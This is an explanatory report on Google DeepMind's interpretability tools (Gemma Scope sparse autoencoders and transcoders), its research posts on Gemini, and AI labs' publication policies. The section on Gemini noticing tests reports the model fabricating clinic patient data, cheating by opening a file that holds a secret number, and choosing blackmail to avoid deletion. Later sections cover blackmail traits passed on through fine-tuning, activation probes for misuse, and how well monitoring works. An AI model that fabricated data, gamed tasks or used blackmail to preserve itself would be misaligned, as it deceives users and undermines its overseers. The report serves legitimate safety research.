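Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions that differ only in how many features are active at once. The smallest have about 16,000 features and the largest about a million. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the total as more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

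Gemma Scope was expensive because of the sizes involved. An SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B has two directions of 2,304 numbers per feature, or about 4.8 billion weights, almost twice as many as the model itself. Eight billion tokens of activations from one layer's residual stream take up 8 billion × 2,304 × 4 bytes, or about 74 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations on disk because regenerating them even once would typically have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days.

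Google DeepMind disclosed that Gemma Scope took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B. The ratio suggests that training Gemma 2 9B took at least 1.3 times as much computation as training GPT-3. Anthropic and OpenAI published nothing that would let a reader make a similar estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4.

Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025 and said the collection was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is dated 16 September 2025 but cites a paper from October, so its date does not show when the team finished.

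Most of the new tools are for tracing circuits. Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer, some with a "skip connection", a direct link from the MLP's input to its output. The link handles the linear part of what the MLP does, so the features only have to describe the rest. The crosscoders cover four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used on Haiku, cover every layer at once. The number of weights they need grows with the square of the number of layers, which is probably why the team trained them only for the two smallest models.

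### The JumpReLU rule

Google DeepMind's SAEs use a rule called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. The SAE keeps a feature's score unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. OpenAI's TopK rule instead keeps a fixed number of features for every token.

Training minimises the squared error plus a charge for each active feature:

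L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the example from the start of this report, the scores were 5.0 for "French text", 2.0 for "Past tense" and 0.5 for "Question". Keeping the first two left a squared error of 0.25, and keeping all three left none. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 with two features and 0.3 with three, so this token pushes training to lower the threshold for "Question" below 0.5. If λ is 0.4, the losses are 1.05 and 1.2, so training favours leaving "Question" out. The penalty depends only on how many features are active, so unlike the older penalty, it doesn't push their scores towards zero.

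The thresholds are hard to train. Training calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number, but a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect because no score lies between the old value and the new one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) solved this by estimating the response from scores within a narrow band around the threshold. If the band is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train and too many features stay active, and if it is too wide, the estimates are biased.

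Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations more accurately than TopK SAEs or the same team's earlier Gated SAEs, at the same number of active features. The announcement described the error as significantly lower than with the original kind of SAE. Lieberum and colleagues called the improvement over TopK and Gated SAEs slight.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty so that it pushes each SAE towards a chosen number of active features. They added a second penalty on features that are active too often. Anthropic's Chen and Batson had tried to interpret features of this kind in April 2025. An aggressive version of the second penalty removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

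### Matryoshka training

Gemma Scope 2 also uses a training method named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features* describes the procedure, which has three steps:

1. The researchers put the SAE's features in a list and choose nested groups, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000.
2. For each token, the SAE rebuilds the activations once with each group, using only the features in that group.
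3. Training reduces the total of all these errors, so the features at the top of the list have to work without help from the others.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also covers a variant in which the group sizes change at random during training.

The method is meant to reduce a fault called feature absorption. In an invented example, the word "dog" produces two activations, (3, 4), where the first represents that the word is an animal and the second represents which animal. An SAE could reconstruct them with an "Animal" feature and a "Dog" feature, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). It could also learn a "Dog" feature that includes the animal part, and reconstruct them as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) while "Animal" stays inactive. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second uses one feature instead of two, so the penalty on active features favours it. A researcher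 who used the "Animal" feature to find mentions of animals would then miss every mention of a dog.

Now suppose "Animal" is at the top of the list and forms the smallest group by itself. If it is inactive on "dog", that group's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. If it is active, the error is 4² = 16. This reduction of 9 far outweighs the small penalty for a second active feature, so training keeps "Animal" active.

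Google DeepMind's claims about the benefit of Matryoshka training vary in strength. The December announcement said that the method "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". The team's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, said only that it helps to reduce absorption. McDougall and colleagues listed as an open question whether it helps with feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small SAE splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are among the best on several tests, but that separate training runs may still not find the same important features. Outsiders can check whether they do on Gemma 3, because the team released some of its SAEs in several versions that differ only in their random starting point.

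### How well the tools work

Both technical papers present their results mainly as charts, and both teams warn that researchers do not agree on a reliable way to measure the quality of an SAE. The main test in both papers, which OpenAI had also used, measures how much the model's predictions worsen when the model uses the SAE's reconstruction. The researchers ran it on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens.

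By this test, SAEs on the residual stream did more damage than those on the attention or MLP outputs, although they left about the same share of the activations unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that every later layer depends on the residual stream, so a small error there spreads, while a larger error in a single attention or MLP output changes the stream only slightly. The damage was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English.

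Human raters found features from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally easy to interpret. For Gemma Scope 2, the team replaced the human raters with an automatic detection test of the kind many researchers now use instead of simulation. Rarely active features scored somewhat higher. Larger SAEs and SAEs with more active features reconstructed the activations better without a significant loss in these scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates that features from a model with random weights can score as well as those from a trained one, in which case a good score does not prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

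The researchers also tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B work on the chat version. These SAEs disrupted the chat model only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did. The test prompts came from the data used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which outsiders do not have. The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 were trained on Gemma's answers to prompts from two public collections, so outsiders can reproduce that work much more closely.

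Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders harmed Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did, whereas other researchers had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. They offered several possible explanations, including that transcoders work less well on larger or newer models, and that they or the earlier researchers had made a mistake in their software.

### Downloads and the Neuronpedia demonstration

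Anyone can download the trained tools from Hugging Face. Both releases are under CC-BY-4.0, which lets people copy, adapt and sell the material if they give credit. Gemma 2 has a separate licence that Google wrote.

Gemma Scope 2 has ten repositories, one each for the base and chat versions of every model size. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the guide to one of them, recommends SAEs with about 64,000 or 256,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at once, for most purposes. Users can load an SAE with a few lines of code. The guide mistakenly describes the example folder for the 4B chat model as holding SAEs for the 270M base model, but each SAE comes with a file of its exact settings, so users can check.

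Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page also has tutorials, including one on training a JumpReLU SAE, and a link to Mishax, the internal tool the team uses to read out Gemma's activations. Users therefore get every layer of disclosure in the table that opened this report, although they have to compute the activations themselves.

People who don't write code can explore the releases on Neuronpedia. Its demonstration for the 2024 release, *Gemma Scope* (2024), is a beginners' introduction that uses Gemma 2 2B. Its *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration concentrates on safety-related features in the 27B chat model. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in late January that visitors could browse over 64 million features across the ten Gemma 3 models, although Neuronpedia had not finished uploading them.

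On Neuronpedia, a visitor can open a feature, type in text to see whether the feature activates, search for features by topic, and steer the model. Google DeepMind illustrated steering with a "pirate" feature that makes Gemma write that it enjoys plundering for treasure. Neuronpedia users choose the feature and its strength, unlike in Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

The site also combines work from all three labs. Anthropic's open-source library for attribution graphs now runs on Gemma 3 with Google DeepMind's transcoders. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated some of the labels, such as "references to demo versions or demonstrations" for one Gemma 2 feature, using an explainer that Neuronpedia adapted from OpenAI's 2023 project.

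### What outsiders have done with them

Google DeepMind credits the 2024 release with enabling research on hallucination, on identifying secrets held in a model, and on training safer models. Research by others is more independent, and some of it is unfavourable to SAEs.

Stanford's natural-language-processing group used Gemma 2 and the Gemma Scope SAEs in AxBench, a 2025 comparison of ways to steer a model. It found, according to the subtitle listed on Neuronpedia, that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Lieberum and colleagues had included comparing SAE steering with simpler methods in their list of open problems. Google DeepMind's team has since given basic SAE research lower priority, as it noted in its post about Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers also contain steering results, but outsiders cannot run rival methods on the same models.

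Another study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), tested whether published labels still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. It used existing models, SAEs and labels because other researchers rely on them, and it measured every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The relative effects of the changes followed the same pattern in the 1B and 12B models, and with SAEs of other sizes and with different numbers of active features. A broadly similar pattern appeared in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs trained by a different group. However, readings from the last token of a text cleanly separated the altered texts from the comparison texts, while averages over the whole text did not.

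Only Gemma Scope 2 makes it practical to compare five sizes of one model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) does this to study features that are active on a short prompt but drop out when it becomes part of a longer one. At four depths in each model, it compares the features that dropped out with those that stayed and with a random sample, and scores how interpretable each group is. It also reports steering tests on all five Gemma 3 sizes and on three models from other companies.

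Researchers also use Gemma Scope as a baseline for new methods. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares new kinds of SAE with Gemma Scope's on 113 classification tasks, using only the one or five most useful features for each task. Some of the SAEs in the comparison were trained on about 50 million tokens, while Google DeepMind trained each of its own on at least 4 billion, or at least 80 times as many. The gap in resources that Lieberum and colleagues described was still wide two years after the release.

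### What the releases leave out

Google DeepMind has released no equivalent for Gemini, and neither announcement discusses the omission. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) opened by describing the tools as a way to interpret Gemini 3, but they work only on Gemma 3.

Gemma and Gemini share technology, so a finding about one is some evidence about the other. Some findings carry over between models, as the label study's results on Gemma and Llama suggest, but others don't, as with Google DeepMind's own reversed result on transcoders. Size is a particular concern. In the December announcement, the company justified covering the 27B model by saying that some behaviours only appear at scale. By the same reasoning, a much larger Gemini could have behaviours that no Gemma model shows. The announcement's example was a 27B biology model that helped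 find a possible route to a cancer treatment, and the company acknowledged that it had not trained Gemma Scope 2 on that model either.

Gemma Scope also has gaps within the Gemma family. The 27B version of Gemma 2 has SAEs at only three layers, and the larger Gemma 3 models have no cross-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind trained the SAEs on text resembling the models' training data, which Google has not released, so outsiders training comparable SAEs use public datasets such as the Pile. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026, but the Gemma 4 SAEs that Neuronpedia listed in November came from David Chanin, who maintains an open-source SAE library, not from Google DeepMind.

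Google DeepMind said it released Gemma Scope to help researchers make models safer by finding the causes of jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception. It also had a commercial interest in the release. In 2024 it said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, a post for software developers, presented Gemma Scope as one of three additions to the Gemma 2 family, alongside a new 2B model and a set of safety filters. Researchers who learn interpretability on Gemma are more likely to keep using Google's models. Gemma's weights were also already public, so the SAEs revealed little about the models that competitors could not find out for themselves.

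## Google DeepMind's team updates on Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers can publish almost everything they learn about Gemma, but they also study Gemini, whose weights are private. Their findings on Gemini mostly appear as posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two connected forums for AI safety research. In an early progress update, the researchers wrote that Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" had inspired the post, which also included practical advice on building software for interpretability experiments.

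### Negative results on SAEs

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and seven colleagues posted a set of research snippets that they did not consider a good fit for a paper. The most important one compared SAEs with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes in a model's activations and answers one yes-or-no question about them:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is an offset. The function σ turns the total, w·h + b, into a probability between 0 and 1. For the activations (3.4, 3.7, 2.0) in the earlier SAE example, weights of (0.5, −0.2, 0.9) and an offset of −2 give a total of 0.76 and a probability of about 0.68.

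A researcher can instead train the probe on an SAE's feature scores, which in that example were 5.0 for "French text" and 2.0 for "Past tense". If features match real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern in its training examples, and should work better on unfamiliar texts. The team tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better, and SAEs trained specially on chat data closed only about half of the gap. One possible reason is that an SAE discards part of the activations that an ordinary probe can use.

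The team gave basic SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools. Several of the researchers had built Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released only eight months earlier, so they were publishing evidence against a method they had put a lot of work into. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported the same change in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, written on behalf of the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which includes the interpretability researchers. They wrote that SAEs had given "primarily negative results" on a variety of practical tasks and that the team had moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 to support outside researchers.

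### Pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, explained the new approach in two posts at the start of December 2025 and in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and that interpretability researchers are well placed to solve. It tracks progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. For example, a team that wants to catch hidden misbehaviour could test whether its method finds a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model.

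Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. When its researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being in a test, adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. If simple methods are often good enough, a lab has less need for an SAE of its production model, and so less need to decide whether to release one.

The new approach also changed what the team posted about. Earlier posts were mostly about methods, which the team could demonstrate on Gemma. In 2026 the team posted about the behaviour and training of Gemini.

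### When Gemini notices a test

By the end of July 2026, the team had published five posts in a numbered series of informal updates. The team described the subject of the series as "interpretability and adjacent areas", and most of the content covers the adjacent areas. Several of the posts do not use activations.

In the opening post, *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, Google DeepMind's researchers examined the common assumption that a model behaves better when it notices that it is in a test. Anthropic had found evidence of this in Claude. The team used three public tests in which a model can misbehave:

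- **ODCV-Bench.** In 40 tasks, the model's goal conflicts with ethics. In one of them, a clinic must pass an audit, and the model has to decide whether to invent missing patient data. The team ran 400 trials per model.
- **Secret Number.** The model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and the answers "higher" and "lower" are wrong 30% of the time. With reliable answers, about ten guesses would be enough, but with these an honest player will usually fail. The model can cheat by opening the file that contains the number.
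- **Blackmail.** The model plays an AI that is about to be deleted. It knows from emails that the executive responsible is having an affair. The team ran 100 trials per model.

Another language model read Gemini's written reasoning and rated, from 0 to 5, how clearly Gemini treated the scenario as contrived. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in trials with clear signs of this awareness as in all trials. But it behaved better than average when it mentioned a trap or a safety test in its reasoning, and worse when it mentioned a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one ODCV-Bench trial, Gemini identified "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

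The researchers acknowledged that they had found an association but had no direct evidence that seeing a situation as a puzzle causes the bad behaviour. If it does, a bad test result can exaggerate how badly a model would behave in real use, just as a good one can understate it. They also warned that this does not excuse the behaviour, since a real situation might look like a puzzle too.

The team is unusually open about Gemini in the post. It chose tests on which Gemini's results were striking, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to show that other models can pass them, and quoted randomly chosen passages from Gemini's unedited reasoning. The team did not rate the awareness of the other two models because their developers supply only summaries of their reasoning. Anyone can run the tests, but repeating the main analysis on Gemini requires its full reasoning, which the team could read because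 it works for Google DeepMind.

### Comparing versions of Gemini

The next post describes what the team calls model diffing agents, which look for differences between two models without knowing what to look for. An AI agent has up to ten rounds to send prompts to both models, compare up to five answers at a time from each, form a hypothesis and test it. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings.

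Most of these were harmless quirks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, often named the hero of a short story Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names. Others concerned safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused all the agent's unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sometimes complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave suicide helplines when it refused to help with weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm.

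To check the method, the team gave a model secret rules, such as replying in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent could earn half a point for finding the behaviour and half for finding its trigger, and it was better at finding the behaviour. For the French rule, it reported that replies switched to English at around 180 characters, which the team accepted as a full answer. With subtler rules, such as changing the indentation in code, an agent that saw both the original and altered models almost always did better than one that saw only the altered model.

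The agent failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. It found several real differences, such as shorter answers, but not the intended one. The team attributed the failure to the model's training, which had also changed much else.

The agent works only from the models' answers, and the team published its prompts, so a customer could repeat the work on any versions of Gemini that Google still offers. Because the method uses no activations, the team could report on Gemini without saying anything about its internal structure.

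### Supervised fine-tuning as the source of safety behaviour

To build a chatbot, a lab first pretrains a model to predict text, then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well. Many people would expect reinforcement learning to matter most for safety, and the team expected something similar.

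Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT after pretraining with the versions that customers use. The results were "remarkably similar" across tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and had other models look for unwanted behaviour, but warned that many of the detections were probably false.

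The experiment shows that the later stages changed little on these tests, but it does not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. The researchers credit the combination in the text but only SFT in the title. One reader asked how the model scored after pretraining only, the natural comparison. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the result would be little evidence about other companies' models. The researchers had warned against applying the result to other model families or assuming that it would hold for future versions of Gemini.

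The team named the models and described the tests, but referred to the fine-tuning data only as "the Gemini mixture". Readers asked whether Google uses the same data for its production models, and which kinds of training counted as SFT. Google DeepMind's researchers called SFT a "high leverage place to intervene" on Gemini's safety and behaviour, so other developers would have good reason to want to know what the mixture contains. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment, because it starts from versions of Gemini that Google does not offer to customers.

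### Why removing bad examples fails

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, posted on 14 June 2026, explains why deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works badly as a way to keep Gemini from learning it. Google DeepMind's researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and choosing blackmail in a contrived test.

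The team traced the traits by swapping parts of the training data. They took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the traits, and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to those prompts. The model still doubted the date and chose blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but mostly did not when other companies' models had, so it was picking up these two traits from the answers. Negative emotion fell whichever model wrote the answers, which suggests that it depends on the prompts in Google's own data.

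The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 of the 10,000, an answer mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating those 734 differently from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From the Olmo data | Yes |
| From the Olmo data | From Gemini | No |
| Deleted, with their prompts | From Gemini | Yes, almost as much as before |

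Deleting examples does not teach the model a different behaviour, so the model has to infer what to do about dates from the remaining answers, which also came from Gemini. Blackmail followed the same pattern for 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play, and the researchers concluded that Gemini often chooses blackmail because it tends to play along with a story. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts where either model had refused a request also increased blackmail.

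One explanation for such transfers is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from unrelated data generated by a closely related model. It normally requires both models to start from the same initial weights, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The team considered several other explanations but could not settle on one, and it still does not know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

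The comparison with Olmo also made the post more useful to outsiders, because Olmo's prompts and answers are public and another group could run the same swaps on an open-weight model. As in the previous post, the team did not describe Google's own SFT data, although it measured the traits that the data produces.

### Training Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents

The fifth post, which appeared between mid-June and the end of July 2026, tests whether better data can add good traits. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote a short list of traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate two kinds of training material from it:

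1. Documents such as blog posts, emails and research papers that describe Gemini as having these traits. The model trained on these before it learned to chat.
2. Conversations in which the assistant shows a trait without mentioning it. The model trained on these as part of SFT.

They measured the effect with four tests that differed from the training material. One tested whether the model, acting as a therapist, would confirm a client's delusions. The conversations improved the results on all four tests and the documents on most, and the two often worked better together.

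The team gave as much space to its failures as to its results. Early on, it tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was vague, and the model learned to ask even about "What is 1+1?". Each training example had been reasonable, but together they contained far too many requests for clarification. The team then built a tool that searches a whole dataset for overused patterns. One pattern it found was opening an answer by validating the user's feelings. When the researchers removed those examples and retrained, such openings fell from 26% to 20% of the model's answers, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. Training on documents took many weeks of staff time before it worked, and at first it often seriously damaged the model's abilities.

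The team checked the final models for such damage with SWE-Bench, which tests how well a model fixes real software faults, and with a test in which judges compare two models' answers. According to a footnote, both scores are relative to a version of the model without synthetic data. If that version solved 60% of the SWE-Bench problems and a retrained one solved 57%, for example, readers would learn only that the retrained model did 95% as well. Relative scores show whether the training did harm, but not how capable either version is. The team did not say why it reported the scores this way.

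### What outsiders can repeat

The five posts give outsiders different amounts to work with.

| Subject of the post | What an outsider can repeat | What only Google has |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a test | The tests, on any model | Gemini's full reasoning |
| Comparing versions | The whole method, on versions Google still offers | Nothing essential |
| SFT and safety | The public tests | Gemini after pretraining, and the SFT data |
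| Removing bad examples | The swaps, on an open-weight model | Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining |
| Synthetic documents | The recipe, on an open-weight model | Early versions of Gemini 3 Flash |

The posts give many details about Gemini's faults and the order of its training, but few about its construction. Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers on features had to leave out layer numbers and dimensions that the work directly involved, but a comparison of answers can be complete without such figures.

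### Probes in the production model

The interpretability team has also worked on a safeguard in Google's products that uses Gemini's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes probes that detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes activations for every prompt anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, while a second language model that checks each prompt has to process the whole text again.

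The main difficulty is that a probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones. If a hypothetical probe gives ten harmful tokens a score of 5 each and every other token a score of 0, the average is 2.5 in a 20-token prompt, which is easy to notice, but 0.005 in a 10,000-token document. The researchers developed probes that give more weight to the highest scores, although taking the highest of many scores also raises the risk of false alarms. They found that they needed varied training data as well as a better design.

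The acknowledgements show that much of this work happened outside the interpretability team. They list 15 people who worked on adding probes to production versions of Gemini, and thank a separate team for a "helpful-only" variant, a version trained to comply with requests that the public model would refuse. Shah and Farquhar describe probes as a complex change because they affect many parts of the system that runs Gemini. They credit Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, with making the company start early enough.

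The paper shows that Google monitors Gemini's activations for misuse, and it gives other developers a method they can apply to their own models. Shah and Farquhar say it contains "some of our learnings". They also say that most of the work on safeguards against severe risks is unpublished, but they don't give a reason. Another group in the same department has not yet published most of its experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer so that a weaker judge can evaluate it.

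### A transparency audit of DiffusionGemma

Much of the team's work on Gemini relies on the model's written reasoning. Some newer designs do more of their computation without writing anything readable, and preparing for such models is one of the team's main goals. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) examines one of them, a text diffusion model that refines a passage over several passes instead of writing one token after another. The paper compares it with Gemma 4, an ordinary model, and not with Gemini.

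Their measure is opaque serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another between states that people can read. A model that needs 50 such steps to write each token has an opaque serial depth of about 50, because people can read each token. A diffusion model that makes 20 passes of 50 steps before it settles on the words has a depth of 1,000, unless people can read what it carries from one pass to the next.

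DiffusionGemma's depth was 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 when the states between its passes were counted as unreadable. Google DeepMind's interpretability and text diffusion teams applied the logit lens, an older technique for turning activations into words, to those states. When they removed everything they could not interpret with the lens, the model performed as well as before, so it evidently relied on the readable part. Counting the states as readable reduced the ratio to 1.1. The teams found that monitoring DiffusionGemma works about as well as monitoring Gemma 4, but they cautioned that reading a model's intermediate states does not explain how it gets from one to the next.

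These figures are relative, like the capability scores for Gemini 3 Flash. But because Gemma 4's weights are public, anyone can work out its opaque serial depth and convert the ratios into numbers of steps.

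## Who approves publication inside the three labs

Researchers at all three labs need company approval to publish a paper. The companies have said little about who decides or how. Most of what outsiders know comes from former employees, forum comments by staff, and press reports that rely on unnamed employees. Much of it is about safety or security research in general, and only a small part is about interpretability.

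A 2025 forum essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, collects accounts from all three labs. Its writer searched for the labs' publication policies and questioned current and former employees, whom the essay does not name. The writer was confident that the labs keep some safety research internal but "much less confident" about why, and warned that parts of the essay were speculative.

### Anthropic

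Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) divides the company's research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to behave as people intend. "Alignment science" studies whether they do, and includes interpretability. Anthropic said it generally published the last two types but not capabilities research.

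A reader of the statement asked on a forum whether Anthropic should keep more of its interpretability research private, giving the example of Hyena, a new network design from Stanford's Hazy Research lab. In a transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Hyena replaces attention with a method based on convolutions, which combine tokens with far less computation, so a model can handle much longer texts. Its designers cited several results from the Transformer Circuits Thread and wrote that their work "wouldn't have been possible" without progress in fields including mechanistic interpretability.

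Elhage and colleagues had worked out what attention heads do in small transformers, and anyone designing a replacement for attention needs to know what the replacement must be able to do. So their research, which was meant to make models easier to understand, also helped other people build cheaper ones.

The reader also mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic counted RLHF as safety research, although it also makes chatbots more useful and so more profitable. In the spring of 2022 the company had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. The reader saw a tension between holding Claude back and publishing the kind of technique that gave it much of its value.

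Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of its interpretability researchers, replied that the company did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". Anthropic judged each release individually, weighing the expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases went to a formal review for infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Olah declined to discuss in detail what the company considered safe, because he thought it would be irresponsible.

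Olah was speaking for the company, so his reply is close to an official statement, and it covers interpretability directly, but it is still only a forum comment. He did not say who carries out the review, how many papers had gone through it, or whether it had ever stopped one, and he did not mention competition. A year later, Templeton and colleagues gave both safety and competition as their reasons for leaving out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so someone at Anthropic must also check papers for commercial secrets, whether or not this is part of the infohazard review.

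Forum users cited Olah's comment in April 2023, while debating whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research at all, and were still citing it in September 2024. By then the complaint was that too little research was being published. Zach Stein-Perlman, who comments on AI companies' safety practices, wrote in 2024 that Anthropic seemed to have made no commitment to publish its safety research. He counted only about five papers that year from a very large safety team and inferred that the company was probably withholding a lot of work.

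Anthropic's leaders had given a different impression on podcasts. Its president, Daniela Amodei, had said that the company publishes its safety research, and Olah had said that it did not "want to hoard safety knowledge". Stein-Perlman pointed out that Olah had promised less in his written comment. A policy of publishing a paper only when the safety benefit exceeds the risk still lets Anthropic withhold a paper that meets this condition.

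Stein-Perlman's suspicions were mainly about methods for supervising very capable models and defences against jailbreaks and misuse. He did not list interpretability among the withheld subjects, and his count probably left out informal notes such as the Circuits Updates. He also suggested that Anthropic could share its techniques privately with other labs. In some cases this would bring most of the benefit of publication, and the company would lose little except its commercial advantage.

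One person who replied was more sympathetic, because Anthropic's interpretability research had already helped someone else advance capabilities, perhaps a reference to Hyena. This commenter had also heard that Anthropic was short of people with enough knowledge and discretion to evaluate work that was "probably fine to publish" but still needed checking. If so, harmless papers may stay unpublished because nobody qualified has time to check them. The commenter largely accepted this explanation and estimated a 17% chance that in four years it would seem obvious that Anthropic had been holding back alignment research to win a race. The estimate was low partly because the commenter expected the matter to remain unclear.

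Another commenter guessed that a demanding review might put researchers off. Someone who needs a senior colleague's approval, or faces a long process, may move on to other work, so a paper could stay private without being rejected.

In a separate discussion of Anthropic's internal policies, a forum user expected the infohazard review to be good but was "not confident" and wanted to see the details. An Anthropic employee had already explained, about a different policy, that internal documents take a lot of time to prepare for release and that people might seize on a misinterpretation. The user then suggested, as a compromise, that an outside auditor read the policies and publish an opinion on them.

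Two unnamed Anthropic researchers gave the essay's writer broadly similar accounts. In late 2023, the first described a policy of publishing safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, but added that not everything was published. The writer's impression was that Anthropic counted commercial losses against publication but gave them less weight than the benefits. In 2025, the second said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", and that teams weighed a paper's likely usefulness against the effort of writing it. Neither account was specifically about interpretability.

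### Google DeepMind

Google tightened its control over papers before it merged its Google Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) draws on internal messages and interviews with researchers to describe a "sensitive topics" review that Google introduced that year. Google already checked papers for problems such as trade secrets. Under the new procedure, it also asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, such as analysing faces or classifying people by race, gender or political affiliation.

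The longer list in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) includes the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, but not interpretability. According to an internal page that reporters Dave and Dastin quoted, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

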